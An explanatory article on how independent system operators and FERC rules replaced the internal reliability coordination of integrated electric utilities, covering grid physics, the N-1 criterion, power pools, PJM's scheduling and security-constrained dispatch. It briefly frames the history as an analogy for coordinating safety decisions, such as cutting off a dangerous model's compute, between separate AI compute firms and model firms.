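# Independent system operators and the coordination of reliability among separate electricity firms, with their lessons for AI safety

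## What did integrated utilities coordinate internally?

An electricity grid connects power plants to customers and works as a single system, even when many companies own its parts. For most of the twentieth century, one company, called a vertically integrated utility, usually owned all the power plants, high-voltage lines and local wires in its territory. From about 1990, governments in many countries began to split these utilities into separate businesses, and outside bodies took over the work of keeping the system stable. The best known is the independent system operator (ISO), which runs a transmission grid, and usually its wholesale power market, without owning plants or lines.

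A similar problem could arise in artificial intelligence. Compute firms supply the chips, data centers and cloud services that model firms use to train and run AI models, and a structural separation rule would forbid one company from doing both. Some safety decisions, such as cutting off a dangerous model's computing power, would then involve more than one company, which raises the question of whether a body like a system operator could coordinate them.

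### How the grid works

Electricity supply has several stages. Generation turns fuel, falling water, wind or sunlight into power. Transmission carries that power over long distances at high voltage, and distribution delivers it at lower voltage to homes and businesses. The MIT economist Paul Joskow (2000), in *Deregulation and Regulatory Reform in the U.S. Electric Power Sector*, counts retailing (buying power in bulk, metering and billing) as a further function, though the line between retailing and distribution is unclear.

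For most of the industry's history, nobody could store electricity cheaply in bulk. Large batteries have eased this a little, but supply still has to match use at every moment. The large generators on an interconnection, a region whose alternating-current lines are all connected, turn in step. In North America they produce current that alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz. When customers draw more power than the turbines are putting in, the missing energy comes from the spinning mass of the generators, and every machine on the interconnection slows slightly. A surplus speeds them all up. Within seconds, devices called governors detect the change and open or close the turbine valves. If the governors can't stop a drop in frequency, protective switches disconnect the big steam turbines, which can be damaged by running too far from their normal speed. Losing those turbines reduces supply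 and lowers the frequency further.

Nobody can trace the output of a particular plant to a particular customer. Joskow compares the network to a pool that all generators fill and all customers drain, while an operator has to hold the level constant. When he wrote, a company whose plant failed could not cut off only the customers who had bought that plant's power, so the failure lowered the level for everyone.

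Power also spreads over every available path between two points, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Suppose identical lines join three towns, A, B and C, in a triangle, and a company in A sells 300 megawatts (MW) to a buyer in B. The direct line has half the impedance of the route through C, so it carries 200 MW and the route through C carries 100 MW. If the company that owns C's lines was already using them fully, the sale overloads them even though that company had no part in it.

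Engineers call this loop flow. Gegax and Nowotny (1993), in *Competition and the Electric Utility Industry*, quote a 1981 publication of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales in the United States. It said that loop flows of 300 to 600 MW were common between the Rocky Mountain area and the systems of Arizona and New Mexico. These flows used up line capacity that could have carried cheap coal-fired power south to replace oil-fired power. Gegax and Nowotny also describe a utility that built a new line to bring in power from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. A neighboring utility objected that loop flow from the line would force it to spend money protecting its own system. The neighbor won in arbitration.

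### The N-1 criterion and operating reserve

Lines and plants fail without warning, and a failure redistributes power across the network faster than a person can react. Operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion: they run the grid so that the loss of any single element, such as a line, transformer or generator, does not overload or destabilize the rest. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 1,000 MW, connect a group of plants to a city. If they carried 2,000 MW together and one failed, the other would have to take the full load and would overheat, sag and fail too. Under N-1 the operator therefore limits the pair to about 1,000 MW, or a little more because lines can usually bear extra load for a short time. On an ordinary day the unused half of the capacity looks like waste, and a plant owner with cheap power to sell could profit from using it.

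*Electric Utility Restructuring* (Abel, Parker and Stitt, 2005), a report for the US Congress, gives the industry's two-part definition of reliability. "Security" is the ability to withstand sudden disturbances such as a short circuit or the unexpected loss of a system element, which is close to the N-1 requirement. "Adequacy" is the ability to supply all customers at all times, allowing for scheduled outages and a reasonable number of unscheduled ones.

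Generators provide security through operating reserve, capacity that the operator holds back to replace a failed plant within minutes. Spinning reserve comes from machines already turning in step with the grid that can deliver their full extra output within ten minutes. Non-spinning reserve comes from plants that can start and connect within ten or thirty minutes, or from customers who have agreed to switch off. Gegax and Nowotny put typical reserves at 15 to 30 percent of the capacity on line.

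Companies can spend less on reserve by sharing it. If two isolated companies each have a largest plant that produces 800 MW, each needs 800 MW of reserve to survive losing that plant. If strong lines join them, a combined 800 MW is enough to cover the loss of either plant. Each company then depends on the other to hold its share and release it on request.

### Four jobs under one management

The shortest job was balancing, second by second. Each utility, or a group of utilities in a power pool, kept supply equal to demand in its own part of the interconnection, which engineers then called a control area. (The company or body that does this is now a balancing authority.) A computer in the control room continually worked out a figure called the area control error:

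area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here β is a constant, in megawatts per hertz, that measures how strongly the area's own machines respond to a change in frequency. Suppose a plant fails in a neighboring area. Frequency drops, the home area's governors push out some extra power, and the two terms cancel, so the home control room does nothing further. In the area that lost the plant, the error equals the lost output, and that area's control room has to replace it. Each company could therefore tell from the formula whether an imbalance was its own to correct. The control room made the correction by sending automatic signals to plants that the same company owned, so nobody had to agree on a price for the service, and the companies seldom calculated one.

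Integrated utilities scheduled plant operation and repairs over days and weeks. Large steam plants need hours to start, so planners chose in advance which ones to have ready, taking the cheapest whose power the lines could carry. A company that owned both a plant and the line leading from it could repair both at the same time and lose the plant's output once instead of twice.

Joskow points out that an effective response to a failed line can require several distant generators to act together. An operator may have to order one plant to reduce output and another to increase it to relieve an overloaded path. If that fails, the last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the system. Inside an integrated utility, operators gave these orders to colleagues, and the company absorbed the cost whichever part of the business incurred it.

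Integrated utilities planned years ahead. A city short of power can get a new plant nearby or a new line to plants elsewhere, so plants and lines are partly substitutes. They are also complements, because a utility can't sell a plant's power without a line to carry it. Michaels (2006), in *Vertical Integration and the Restructuring of the U.S. Electricity Industry*, argues that each new facility changes the value of all the others, and that a company owning most of them is best placed to understand these interactions. State commissions approved large investments and set prices that recovered their cost. In return, the utility had to serve every customer in its territory. Abel and colleagues note that responsibility for outages was clear.

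All this applied only within each company's system, and American companies were small compared with the grids they shared. Joskow counts more than 100 investor-owned utilities and over 140 control areas on three interconnections, the Eastern, the Western and the Texas. In England and in France, one company ran the whole national network. American utilities handled the spillovers between them through voluntary operating rules. They developed these rules in the forerunner of today's North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a council they had set up after the Northeastern blackout of 1965. Joskow adds that the rules relied on neighbors who had reason to cooperate, since each had its own captive customers and they hardly competed.

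### What integration saves

Economists explain vertical integration mostly by the cost of contracts between separate firms. A power plant needs a line to deliver its power, and it cannot move once built. Michaels describes the hold-up problem that can arise when the plant and the line have different owners. The line's owner can refuse to pay more than the plant's running costs, and the plant's owner, having already spent the money to build it, may have to accept. The owner of a plant that the system badly needs on a hot afternoon can exploit the line's owner in the same way. A long contract can guard against both problems, but the parties would have to specify in advance when and how much the system will need the plant, which depends on weather and on failures that nobody can foresee. Common ownership removes the conflict because the plant and the line belong to the same firm.

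*Markets for Power* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1983), the book that framed the debate, evaluated four proposals for deregulating the industry and concluded that none was a panacea. One of the four was close to what many places later adopted, with competing generators, independent transmission bodies and separate companies for distribution and retail. Pollitt (2024), in *Paul Lewis Joskow (1947-)*, notes that people often cite the book as a landmark argument for liberalization, although it favored gradual, voluntary separation, with new long-term contracts to replace the ties that separation would cut. In his later paper, Joskow explained more specifically that the large economies came from using plants and transmission together, over periods "from seconds to decades". Single plants had never been much of a natural monopoly, since hundreds of utilities ran them.

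Several groups have estimated these economies by comparing the cost of an integrated firm with the summed costs of separate firms doing the same work. Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt (2017), in *Vertical disintegration in the European electricity sector*, used data on 28 large utilities in 16 European countries from 2000 to 2010. Joining generation to transmission saved about 14 percent for a utility of median size and 21 percent for one of mean size, which was much larger in their sample. The earlier estimates they survey vary widely. For generation and transmission alone, Roland Meyer found savings of only about 4 percent for the average US firm. For generation and distribution, US estimates run from 4.4 percent (Triebs and colleagues) to 42 percent (Kwoka, for the mean utility in 1989). The model used by Triebs and colleagues allows for specialized and integrated firms using different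 technology, so some of the higher estimates may rest on the assumption that both use the same technology.

The figures also mix different kinds of saving. *Measuring economies of horizontal and vertical integration in the US electric power industry* puts the cost of a complete break-up at 13.5 percent for the average US company, but that break-up also separates nuclear, conventional and hydroelectric plants from one another. Meyer (2012), in *Vertical Economies and the Costs of Separating Electricity Supply*, attributes a main part of the savings to lower market risk, because a company that both generates power and sells it to households is protected against swings in the wholesale price. A company can keep that protection even if its plants are separated from transmission lines. The coordination losses that a good system operator might prevent are therefore smaller than these estimates,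 perhaps much smaller. The estimates also cover cost, not reliability. As late as 2006, Michaels, who defends integration, could find no public study of how separation affects reliability.

### Why governments separated plants from lines anyway

A utility that owns both transmission lines and power plants can keep competitors out. Otter Tail Power, a utility in Minnesota, owned the only transmission lines to several towns. The towns' own small distribution utilities had found cheaper power elsewhere, and Otter Tail refused to carry it. According to Michaels, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that the refusal violated the antitrust laws and that the government could order the company to carry the power.

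An open refusal to carry a rival's power is easy to recognize, but a refusal based on a low estimate of a line's spare capacity is harder to detect. Spare capacity depends on which plants are running, where customers are drawing power and what margin N-1 requires, and the line's owner calculates it. An owner that also sells power gains from a low estimate whenever a rival asks to use the line. Pollitt reports that Joskow and Jean Tirole later showed in a formal model that joint ownership of plants and lines would raise generation prices and shut out other generators.

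Michaels accepts that discrimination can happen but doubts that it justifies breaking up companies. A rule could oblige a utility to carry other firms' power on the same terms as its own, and he argues that favoring one's own plants may sometimes be efficient. The dispute depends on whether an outsider can tell a real limit on a line from one the utility claims for its own advantage. If regulators can check, an access rule is enough and preserves the savings from integration. Otherwise, someone with no stake in the answer has to calculate the limit. FERC eventually encouraged this second approach, under which utilities could keep their lines but handed their operation to an independent body.

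The other argument for separation concerned investment. Under regulated monopoly, Joskow writes, a company that was good at building power plants could not expand into the territory of one that was bad at it. Many utilities had also spent heavily on nuclear plants that turned out to cost far more than the alternatives. He expected competition to improve such decisions over the long run but to make short-run operation somewhat worse, because integrated utilities already did that well. He made these forecasts when the American markets were only a year or two old.

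### Which decisions needed a new owner

Once plants and lines belonged to different companies, somebody else had to decide how much each plant should produce from minute to minute, how much reserve to hold and who should pay for it. Somebody also had to coordinate repairs. Abel and colleagues report that after most of California's utilities sold their plants, the new ISO had no real control over when the buyers took units out of service for maintenance. It tried publishing the outages on a website to encourage owners to bring plants back. FERC eventually gave it the authority to demand outage schedules, but by then owners faced allegations that they had shut plants for market reasons, regardless of what the system needed.

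Emergency commands also lost the backing of a shared employer when utilities were split up. In an integrated utility, a manager who ignored the control room answered to the company that ran it. An independent generator is bound by a contract instead, and the American Antitrust Institute (2018) reports that generators have at times failed to meet their obligations, knowing that the penalties were limited. The institute describes this as an apparent cause of lower reliability but does not measure the size of the effect.

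Restructuring separated the planning of generation from the planning of transmission. The new generating companies chose their own sites, and NERC, in a warning that Michaels quotes, complained that they built near fuel, cooling water and an existing line instead of near customers. Someone else then had to design the transmission to match, which NERC expected to take longer now that the work no longer happened "within a single organization". The distribution companies kept the duty to serve, but the generators they depended on no longer had that duty. California's legislature acknowledged the change in its 1996 restructuring law, under which responsibility for short- and long-term reliability would move from the utilities and their regulators to the ISO and "various market-based mechanisms".

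## How did independent system operators take over that work?

Before restructuring began, neighboring utilities in parts of the northeastern United States had already formed power pools to share reserves and save fuel. A pool ran many companies' plants from one control room. Three of today's system operators grew out of these pools.

### Power pools

Rose and Burns (1997), in *Summary of Key State Issues of FERC Orders 888 and 889*, distinguish tight pools from loose ones and count four tight pools: New York, New England, a smaller one in Michigan and the Pennsylvania-New Jersey-Maryland Interconnection (PJM), which dates from 1927. Members of a tight pool kept their plants and lines, but a central control room decided how much each plant produced, much as if one company owned them all. Suppose a New Jersey utility was about to run a plant at $30 a megawatt-hour (MWh) while a Pennsylvania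 plant could supply the same power for $20. The control room would use the Pennsylvania plant, and the two companies would share the $10 saving afterward.

In a loose pool, such as the Mid-Continent Area Power Pool in the upper Midwest, each member dispatched its own plants and ran its own control area. The members shared reserves, and in many loose pools they transmitted each other's power at a discount.

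Both kinds of pool suited integrated utilities that hardly competed. In the 1980s independent companies began to build plants and sell the output to utilities, and Congress made this easier in 1992. These newcomers depended on their rivals' lines, and often had to pay a separate access charge to every utility along the route, which was called pancaking. Three charges of $3 per MWh would raise the price of power from a $22 plant to $31, so it would lose the sale to a $30 plant beside the customer. Rose and Burns add that a utility could offer its competitors worse transmission service than it used itself, until FERC ruled against the practice in a 1994 case involving American Electric Power. A pool run by the same utilities had the same conflict of interest, since its members decided who could join and who got the discounts.

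### Order 888

FERC applied the equal-service rule to the whole industry in April 1996. *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), known as Order 888, required utilities that owned interstate lines to publish a tariff open to everyone on the same terms. They could keep their power plants, but they had to buy transmission for their own wholesale sales under that tariff, quote separate prices for generation and transmission, and get their information about the lines from the same electronic network as their customers. FERC called this functional unbundling.

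Some companies wanted FERC to make utilities sell their plants or hand their lines to ISOs. FERC instead chose functional unbundling as the less intrusive remedy, although the Federal Trade Commission had warned that it would leave some utilities with both the incentive and the opportunity to exercise market power. FERC also encouraged utilities to form ISOs and set out eleven principles for judging them.

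Two of the principles concerned independence. No class of market participant could control an ISO's decisions, and the ISO and its employees could have no financial interest in any participant. Three more required the ISO to control the operation of its region's transmission lines, take primary responsibility for short-term reliability under NERC and regional standards, and be able to relieve overloaded lines. The other six required a single tariff without pancaking, efficient management, prices that encouraged sensible investment, public information about the grid, coordination with neighbors and a process for settling disputes.

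Order 888 required each tight pool to file a single tariff for its whole system by the end of 1996, but it did not require any pool to become an ISO. FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), known as Order 2000, says this tariff requirement was apparently the main reason PJM, New York and New England created ISOs. Their central control rooms also made the change easier. Rose and Burns note that loose pools might not be able to form ISOs immediately because they had no single control area.

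Elsewhere, progress depended on state governments or on agreement among utilities. California and Texas ordered the creation of ISOs. Utilities in the Midwest planned one without a government mandate or an existing pool to build on. In the Pacific Northwest and the Rocky Mountains, supporters of an ISO called IndeGO gave up after more than two years. The members of the Mid-Continent pool could not agree on an ISO either. Utilities feared that a common tariff would raise transmission rates for some of them and disagreed about how to share the revenue.

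### Order 2000

By 1999 FERC had concluded that functional unbundling was not enough. Customers complained that utilities were still understating the spare capacity on their lines and misusing the emergency procedure for canceling transactions that overloaded a line. Much of this evidence was allegations, and FERC acknowledged that favoritism was often hard to prove afterward. It also believed that many customers kept quiet because they feared retribution from the company that carried their power. FERC argued that even unfounded suspicion could discourage firms from entering the market.

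Electricity trading had also grown too large for the old arrangements. Power marketers, companies that buy and resell electricity, reported sales of 1.8 million MWh in the first quarter of 1995 and over 400 million in the first quarter of 1999, although they often resold the same power several times. Grid operators used the emergency cancellation procedure over 300 times in 1998 and over 400 times in the first ten months of 1999.

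Wisconsin's municipal utilities told FERC about a near miss in 1997. Transactions in the neighboring pool overloaded a major line, and operators in Wisconsin learned of the problem only when the line disconnected itself. Other lines then overloaded, and a large area came close to a blackout. Another group of transmission customers described an attempt to take a line in the same area out of service for repairs. After the owners had stopped every scheduled transaction on it, 500 MW was still flowing, and nobody could find the source. Both groups wanted stronger regional control, so they had reason to choose dramatic cases. But even honest utilities would have had this problem, because each operator could see only part of the grid.

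FERC's answer was the regional transmission organization (RTO), an ISO or similar body that meets the requirements of Order 2000. The rule is still in force, and its text, eCFR's *Regional Transmission Organizations*, lists four required characteristics:

- **Independence.** No market participant may control the RTO's decisions.
- **Scope.** The region must be large enough for the RTO to keep the grid reliable and support a competitive market.
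- **Operational authority.** The RTO directs the transmission lines and acts as security coordinator, the role now called reliability coordinator.
- **Short-term reliability.** The RTO alone is responsible for it, and can order plants to change their output and refuse planned line outages.

FERC allowed existing control centers to keep operating as satellites, provided that the RTO had clear authority to direct them, so an RTO did not have to build a single central control room.

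The rule also requires eight functions. Most of them correspond to work that integrated utilities had done internally or with their neighbors.

| What an RTO must do | How integrated utilities handled it |
|---|---|
| Run the transmission tariff and decide requests for service | Each utility decided whose power to carry |
| Manage congestion through a market | The control room told one of the company's plants to produce less and another to produce more |
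| Deal with loop flow | Each utility managed it on its own lines and negotiated with neighbors |
| Make sure that reserve, balancing and similar services are available | The utility's own plants supplied them |
| Calculate and publish the grid's spare capacity | The utility calculated it, mainly for its own use |
| Monitor the market for abuse and design flaws | No direct equivalent, since the plants did not compete |
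| Plan transmission and arrange for its expansion | The utility planned lines and plants together |
| Coordinate with neighboring regions | Utilities followed voluntary rules and formed pools |

The list has gaps. An RTO can refuse a planned outage of a transmission line, but the rule gives it no such power over repairs to power plants, which was the authority California's ISO turned out to lack. FERC (1999) had also proposed that RTOs should have no control over which plants their owners started up or how much those plants normally produced, so RTOs would have to influence those decisions through markets. The rule also does not make an RTO responsible for resource adequacy, which means having enough generating capacity to meet demand years ahead.

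Joining an RTO was voluntary, but a utility had to file either a proposal or an explanation of what was stopping it. Costello and Burns (2000), in *Regional Transmission Organizations and the Coordination of Regional Electricity Markets*, describe the incentives as carrots and sticks. FERC might allow members a higher return on their transmission investments, and it might make membership a condition for approving a merger. In July 2001 FERC announced that the country should have no more than four RTOs, for the Northeast, Southeast, Midwest and West. By then California's new market had gone through a severe crisis of high prices and blackouts. Utilities and state officials in the Southeast, Northwest and Southwest resisted the plan, and it was never carried out.

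### The transco alternative

The main alternative to an ISO was a transco, a for-profit company that would both own and operate the lines but own no power plants. Its supporters argued that one company could plan, build and maintain the lines more efficiently, and that regulators could reward it for cutting costs. Joskow, whose comments FERC summarizes, argued that an ISO splits the decisions that determine the cost of transmission between two organizations, which makes it harder to hold either to account through financial incentives. He still thought an ISO might be better where so many companies owned lines that nobody could manage loop flow, although this advantage might shrink over time.

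Opponents expected a transco to favor new lines, on which it would earn a return, even where a new power plant would relieve congestion more cheaply. Some consumer advocates feared that it would charge monopoly prices. The Harvard economist William Hogan doubted that a pure transco was viable and suggested that a separate company could own the wires while an ISO ran them.

FERC did not reject transcos. It said that Order 2000 was neutral, though *Order 888*, a column in Public Utilities Fortnightly, described a clear preference for ISOs. Transcos also faced practical obstacles. Utilities can join an ISO without selling anything, while transferring lines to a new company can trigger taxes and complicate existing mortgages. Today none of the large American system operators owns the grid it runs. Independent line companies exist, including one in Wisconsin, but they follow a system operator's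 directions. The transco model lasted longer in England and Wales, where National Grid owned and operated the transmission system from 1990 until the government moved the operating role to a publicly owned body in 2024.

Spiwak (1999), in *You Say ISO, I Say Transco*, raised a more basic objection that applied to both ISOs and transcos. He drew on transaction-cost economics, the theory behind the hold-up problem. According to this theory, a company should do a job itself if the job recurs often, needs specialized equipment with no other use and carries a large risk if it goes wrong. Otherwise it can safely buy the service from someone else. Generating and delivering bulk power meets all three conditions, so Spiwak expected separate firms to coordinate it less efficiently than one integrated firm, whatever kind of regional body sat between them. He accepted that separation could be worthwhile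 where the harm from a utility's market power exceeded the savings from integration, but complained that FERC had never compared the two.

He cited outages, price spikes and an almost 50% fall in new transmission investment as evidence of failure. None of these shows the effect of separation alone. In June 1998, for example, wholesale prices in the Midwest briefly reached $7,500 per MWh, compared with about $40 for the rest of that summer. FERC's staff blamed broken-down plants, hot weather, storm-damaged lines and inexperienced traders.

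Spiwak's argument also fits some of the utility's old jobs better than others. When a line is about to overload, an ISO can order a generator to change its output without negotiating a contract, so for short-term decisions the ISO's authority replaces the utility's. But generators and line owners still make their own decisions about what to build, so investment still involves the problems of contracting between separate firms.

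### From pool to ISO in New York

The members of the New York Power Pool were seven private utilities and the state-owned New York Power Authority. They proposed an ISO in January 1997 and revised the plan that December after talks with the state's regulator and other companies. FERC approved it, with conditions, on June 30, 1998, and the ISO took over from the pool in late 1999.

FERC's *Order Conditionally Authorizing Establishment of Independent System Operator* (1998) sets out the division of work. The ISO took over the pool's job of balancing supply and demand across the state. It also gained authority over a list of important transmission lines and coordinated maintenance. It ran the energy market, using companies' bids to decide which plants to run. Its board members could have no ties to any market participant.

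The utilities kept their lines, their control centers and the staff who physically operated the equipment. For one list of lines, the staff followed the ISO's instructions. For a second list, the utilities only had to notify the ISO before making changes. Most lines at 69 kilovolts or below were on neither list. Power plants also kept sending their data to the utilities, which passed it to the ISO. New York's state regulator wanted the plants to send it directly to the ISO. FERC judged that the switch would be slow and expensive, so it did not require it immediately. It told the utilities not to share the data with their own sales and generation businesses and to work out a timetable for the change.

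The plan also created a separate body, the New York State Reliability Council, to write the rules that the ISO had to follow. National and regional standards already existed, but the utilities wanted rules that met the state's particular needs. They also had considerable influence over those rules. The council began with the old pool's rules, and each of the eight utilities appointed one member of its 13-seat executive committee. A change needed nine votes, so the utilities could not pass one alone, but any five of them could block it.

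Independent generators objected that the utilities would use the council to govern the ISO. FERC called this fear speculative and noted that the council could neither direct the ISO's operations nor enforce the rules. If the ISO disputed a new rule, it could ask for a suspension while a regulator settled the matter. But FERC struck out one provision, which would have let a single utility write a local reliability rule and require the ISO to apply it immediately, even if both the ISO and the council objected. FERC saw that this provision could give a utility a short-term advantage over its competitors.

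Southern Company, a large integrated utility based in Atlanta, later argued that examples like New York proved little. In comments that FERC summarizes, it said that control of the grid in New York, New England and PJM had hardly changed, because their ISOs had already been operating the system for the owners. The industry had little experience of giving a new body control over a region of many states. Southern had its own territory to protect, but its description of New York was largely right. The ISO there inherited a working control room, and the main change was who it answered to. New York's experience is therefore weak evidence about how well a coordinator would do if it had to start without a working control room.

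### The present map

Seven system operators now serve about two-thirds of electricity demand in the United States. PJM has spread west to Illinois, and the Midcontinent ISO, the successor to the Midwest ISO, reaches from the Canadian border to Louisiana. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) covers much of the Great Plains. New England, New York, California and most of Texas have their own operators. FERC has approved PJM, the Midcontinent ISO, SPP and New England's operator as RTOs. The Texas operator answers mainly to the state, because its grid is largely separate from the rest of the country.

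Integrated utilities still run their own grids in most of the Southeast, including Florida, and across much of the West. Many of them trade through regional markets while keeping control of their own lines.

By late 2026 SPP's RTO had expanded beyond the Eastern Interconnection into the Western Interconnection. Headwaters Wire's *FERC accepts SPP tariff creating Montana, Rocky Mountain transmission cost subregions* (2026) reports that FERC approved two new western subregions in November for sharing the cost of some future lines. Later that month, *SPP expands with new Colorado member, $22.8B transmission plan* (Walton, 2026) reported a further addition in Colorado. SPP was still working out how to secure enough generating capacity in its new territory. *SPP’s ‘stop-gap’ resource adequacy plan for Western balancing area panned at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that SPP's own market monitor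 asked FERC to reject a temporary plan, arguing in part that the plan would stifle markets.

SPP and California's ISO are also competing to run day-ahead markets, which schedule power for the following day, for western utilities that have not joined an RTO. Participants keep control of their transmission lines and responsibility for balancing their own areas. In 2025 the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power and owns much of the Northwest's high-voltage grid, chose SPP's market, Markets+. Because other states had long objected to California's control, the state passed a law that year allowing an independent regional organization to govern its ISO's markets. In *Bonneville eyes switch to CAISO’s EDAM from Southwest Power Pool’s Markets+*, Howland (2026) reported in September 2026 that Bonneville was considering moving to the California market if that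 market met certain governance conditions.

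## How does an operator that owns no plants run the grid?

A system operator has to produce the same physical result as an integrated utility's control room, but using plants and lines that many companies own. It approves some of their decisions, buys services from them and gives orders when buying isn't enough. PJM, the largest American operator by demand, publishes its procedures in detail, and the others follow a similar daily sequence.

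### Scheduling repairs

The sequence begins months ahead, when companies ask to take lines out of service. PJM (2026) says in its manual *Transmission Operations* that it will study any outage longer than five days about six months in advance, together with the others expected that month. If two on-time requests conflict, the earlier one gets priority. PJM can refuse or move any outage that threatens reliability. It answers by 2 p.m. two days before the work starts, and the owner's staff must call again half an hour before switching the line off. If the grid then proves too weak without the line, the dispatcher orders the line back into service.

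A damaged line may have to be taken out of service without permission, whatever the consequences. In that case PJM withholds its approval but plans for the outage to happen.

Integrated utilities scheduled plant and line repairs together. To do the same, PJM gives planned plant outages priority over line outages if the plant's owner applies in time, and it expects line owners to schedule their work around the plant outages. A line owner whose work will force a plant to shut down must give the plant at least six weeks' notice. A line owner that applies late can sometimes keep its date by paying for the more expensive generation that its outage makes necessary.

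### Choosing which plants to start

PJM runs an auction the day before the power is needed. This day-ahead market is the first of two linked markets that FERC describes. It creates a financial commitment for each hour, and the real-time market settles the differences between that commitment and what actually happens.

PJM's *Energy & Ancillary Services Market Operations* (2025) gives sellers and buyers until 11 a.m. to submit offers and bids. American markets use three-part offers, as Ela, Chen and Gillain call them in a tutorial on system and market operations. A plant's owner states the cost of starting it, the hourly cost of keeping it running before it delivers any power, and a price for each megawatt-hour it produces. The offer also gives the plant's physical limits, such as how quickly it can change its output and how many hours it must run once started. Owners can instead schedule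 their own plants and accept whatever price results.

PJM then has to decide which plants to start, a task called unit commitment. Suppose plant A costs $6,000 to start and $30 per MWh to run, while plant B costs $500 to start and $45 per MWh to run. To supply 100 MW for two hours, A would cost $12,000 and B $9,500. For ten hours, A would cost $36,000 and B $45,500. The right choice therefore depends on the whole day, and also on every other plant. A hundred plants that can each be on or off have about 10^30 possible combinations in every hour.

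PJM's software schedules power plants using mixed-integer programming, an optimization method in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as 0 for off and 1 for on. One program draws up a 48-hour commitment schedule. A second sets each plant's hourly output and calculates prices. A third simulates the failure of lines and plants under that schedule. If a failure would break a limit, the third program adds that limit to the second as a new constraint. PJM aims to publish the results by 1:30 p.m.

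Integrated utilities have to solve the same problem for their own plants, and FERC noted in 2015 that similar technical limits affect how efficiently they choose which ones to run.

The auction matches supply to buyers' bids, which may differ from what their customers will use. Some participants are traders who sell power they will never produce and buy it back the next day. Suppose buyers bid for 95,000 MW for 6 p.m., but PJM forecasts demand of 100,000 MW. Plants that can meet the bids may be unable to meet the demand, and a large steam plant that nobody has told to start can't help at short notice.

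PJM therefore makes a second selection after 2:15 p.m., once owners have had a chance to revise their offers. In this reliability assessment, it keeps the earlier commitments and adds enough plants to cover its own forecast and reserves. The software minimizes the cost of starting the extra plants and keeping them running, since the aim is to have them ready. PJM repeats the assessment as the forecast changes, and runs some of the checks before the deadlines for ordering pipeline gas so that gas plants can get fuel.

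### Knowing the state of the grid

During the day itself, the operator has to know how power is flowing before it can tell anyone what to do. Thousands of meters report flows, voltages and switch positions, but some readings are wrong or missing. A program called a state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network to find the flows that best fit both the readings and the laws of physics.

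Suppose three lines meet at a substation with no plant or customers. Meters show 100 MW arriving on one line, and 60 MW and 45 MW leaving on the others. The readings can't all be right, because the power entering must equal the power leaving. If the three meters are equally reliable, the best fit adds about 1.7 MW to the first reading and subtracts about 1.7 MW from each of the others. The estimator does this across the whole network at once. It can discard a reading that conflicts badly with nearby readings and calculate the flow on a line that has no meter. PJM's estimator usually produces a new solution every minute.

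The network model also has to be right. If it shows a disconnected line as in service, there may be no set of flows that fits the readings. This problem contributed to the Northeast blackout of 2003. PJM depends on other companies for much of the model's data, including the current state of their equipment.

The operator checks the N-1 criterion with a second program, contingency analysis, which starts from the estimated flows. It removes one line, transformer or generator at a time from the model, recalculates the flows on the rest, and lists the failures that would overload other equipment.

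PJM normally keeps each line within the load it can carry continuously, and runs the system so that no line would exceed a higher emergency rating after a single failure. After a real failure, dispatchers have 30 minutes to rearrange the system so that it could survive the next one. For the largest overloads, those above a level called the load-dump rating, they have five minutes to bring the flow back down.

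The simulations don't cover every possible failure. Two circuits often hang from the same towers, and one accident can disconnect both, but PJM doesn't normally protect against that. It can do so when it declares "conservative operations", for example during severe weather, but this means running more expensive plants.

NERC's *Reliability Functional Model* (2018) observes that many of the old control areas could not monitor on this scale, but PJM still shares the analysis with transmission owners. Large owners must have their own analysis software or be visible in another owner's, and before changing plant output to protect a line, PJM compares its results with the owner's. If they disagree, it follows the more cautious result until engineers find the cause. The owners' control rooms also act as a backup when PJM's tools fail. If PJM loses its view of the grid, it treats this as an emergency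 and has 30 minutes to return the system to limits already known to be safe.

The owners still calculate how much each line can carry, usually with separate ratings for day and night and for each five-degree (Fahrenheit) band of air temperature. PJM reviews changes to these ratings, but if its figure differs from the owner's, it uses the lower one until they resolve the difference. Using the lower figure makes sense for safety, but it leaves owners some room to set limits that serve their own interests, which independent operators were meant to prevent.

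### Dispatch as an optimization

Once the operator knows the limits, it has to choose how much each running plant should produce. Security-constrained dispatch means finding the cheapest set of outputs that still satisfies N-1. Hajiesmaili, Cai and Mallada (2017), in *Understanding the Inefficiency of Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, write the problem in essentially this form. Let qᵢ be the output of the plant at location i, cᵢ its offered price, Qᵢ its capacity and dᵢ the demand there. Let Fₗ be the limit of line l. Then:

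minimize Σ cᵢqᵢ

subject to

- Σ qᵢ = Σ dᵢ (supply equals demand)
- 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ Qᵢ for every plant (no plant exceeds its capacity)
- −Fₗ ≤ Σ Hₗᵢ(qᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ Fₗ for every line l (no line exceeds its limit now)
- −Fₗ ≤ Σ Hₗᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾(qᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ Fₗ for every line l and every other line k (no line would exceed its limit if line k failed)

The shift factor Hₗᵢ is the share of a megawatt produced at location i that flows over line l on its way to a fixed reference point. In the triangle of towns from the first section, a sale from A to B put two-thirds of the power on the direct line, so the shift factor for that line is 2/3, and the factor for the line from A to C is 1/3. If the direct line fails, all the power has to go through C, and the A-to-C factor becomes 1. The superscript k marks these recalculated values.

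The last set of constraints makes the problem large. A network with m lines needs 2m(m − 1) of them, or four for two lines and almost two million for a thousand lines. *Generator Contingency Modeling in Electric Energy Markets* (2019) reports that operators keep the problem manageable by including only a subset of critical line failures in their market software, and that they use shift factors to calculate the resulting flows.

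### An example with two plants

Suppose a western plant offers 300 MW at $20 per MWh and an eastern plant offers 300 MW at $50. All 250 MW of demand is in the east. Two identical 100 MW lines connect west to east and lose no power.

Under the N-1 rule, the two lines together may carry only 100 MW of cheap western power, because either line might have to carry all of it if the other fails. Without the rule, the operator would fill both lines and use the eastern plant for the rest.

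| | Without N-1 | With N-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Western output | 200 MW | 100 MW |
| Eastern output | 50 MW | 150 MW |
| Cost of western power | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of eastern power | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Total for the hour | $6,500 | $9,500 |

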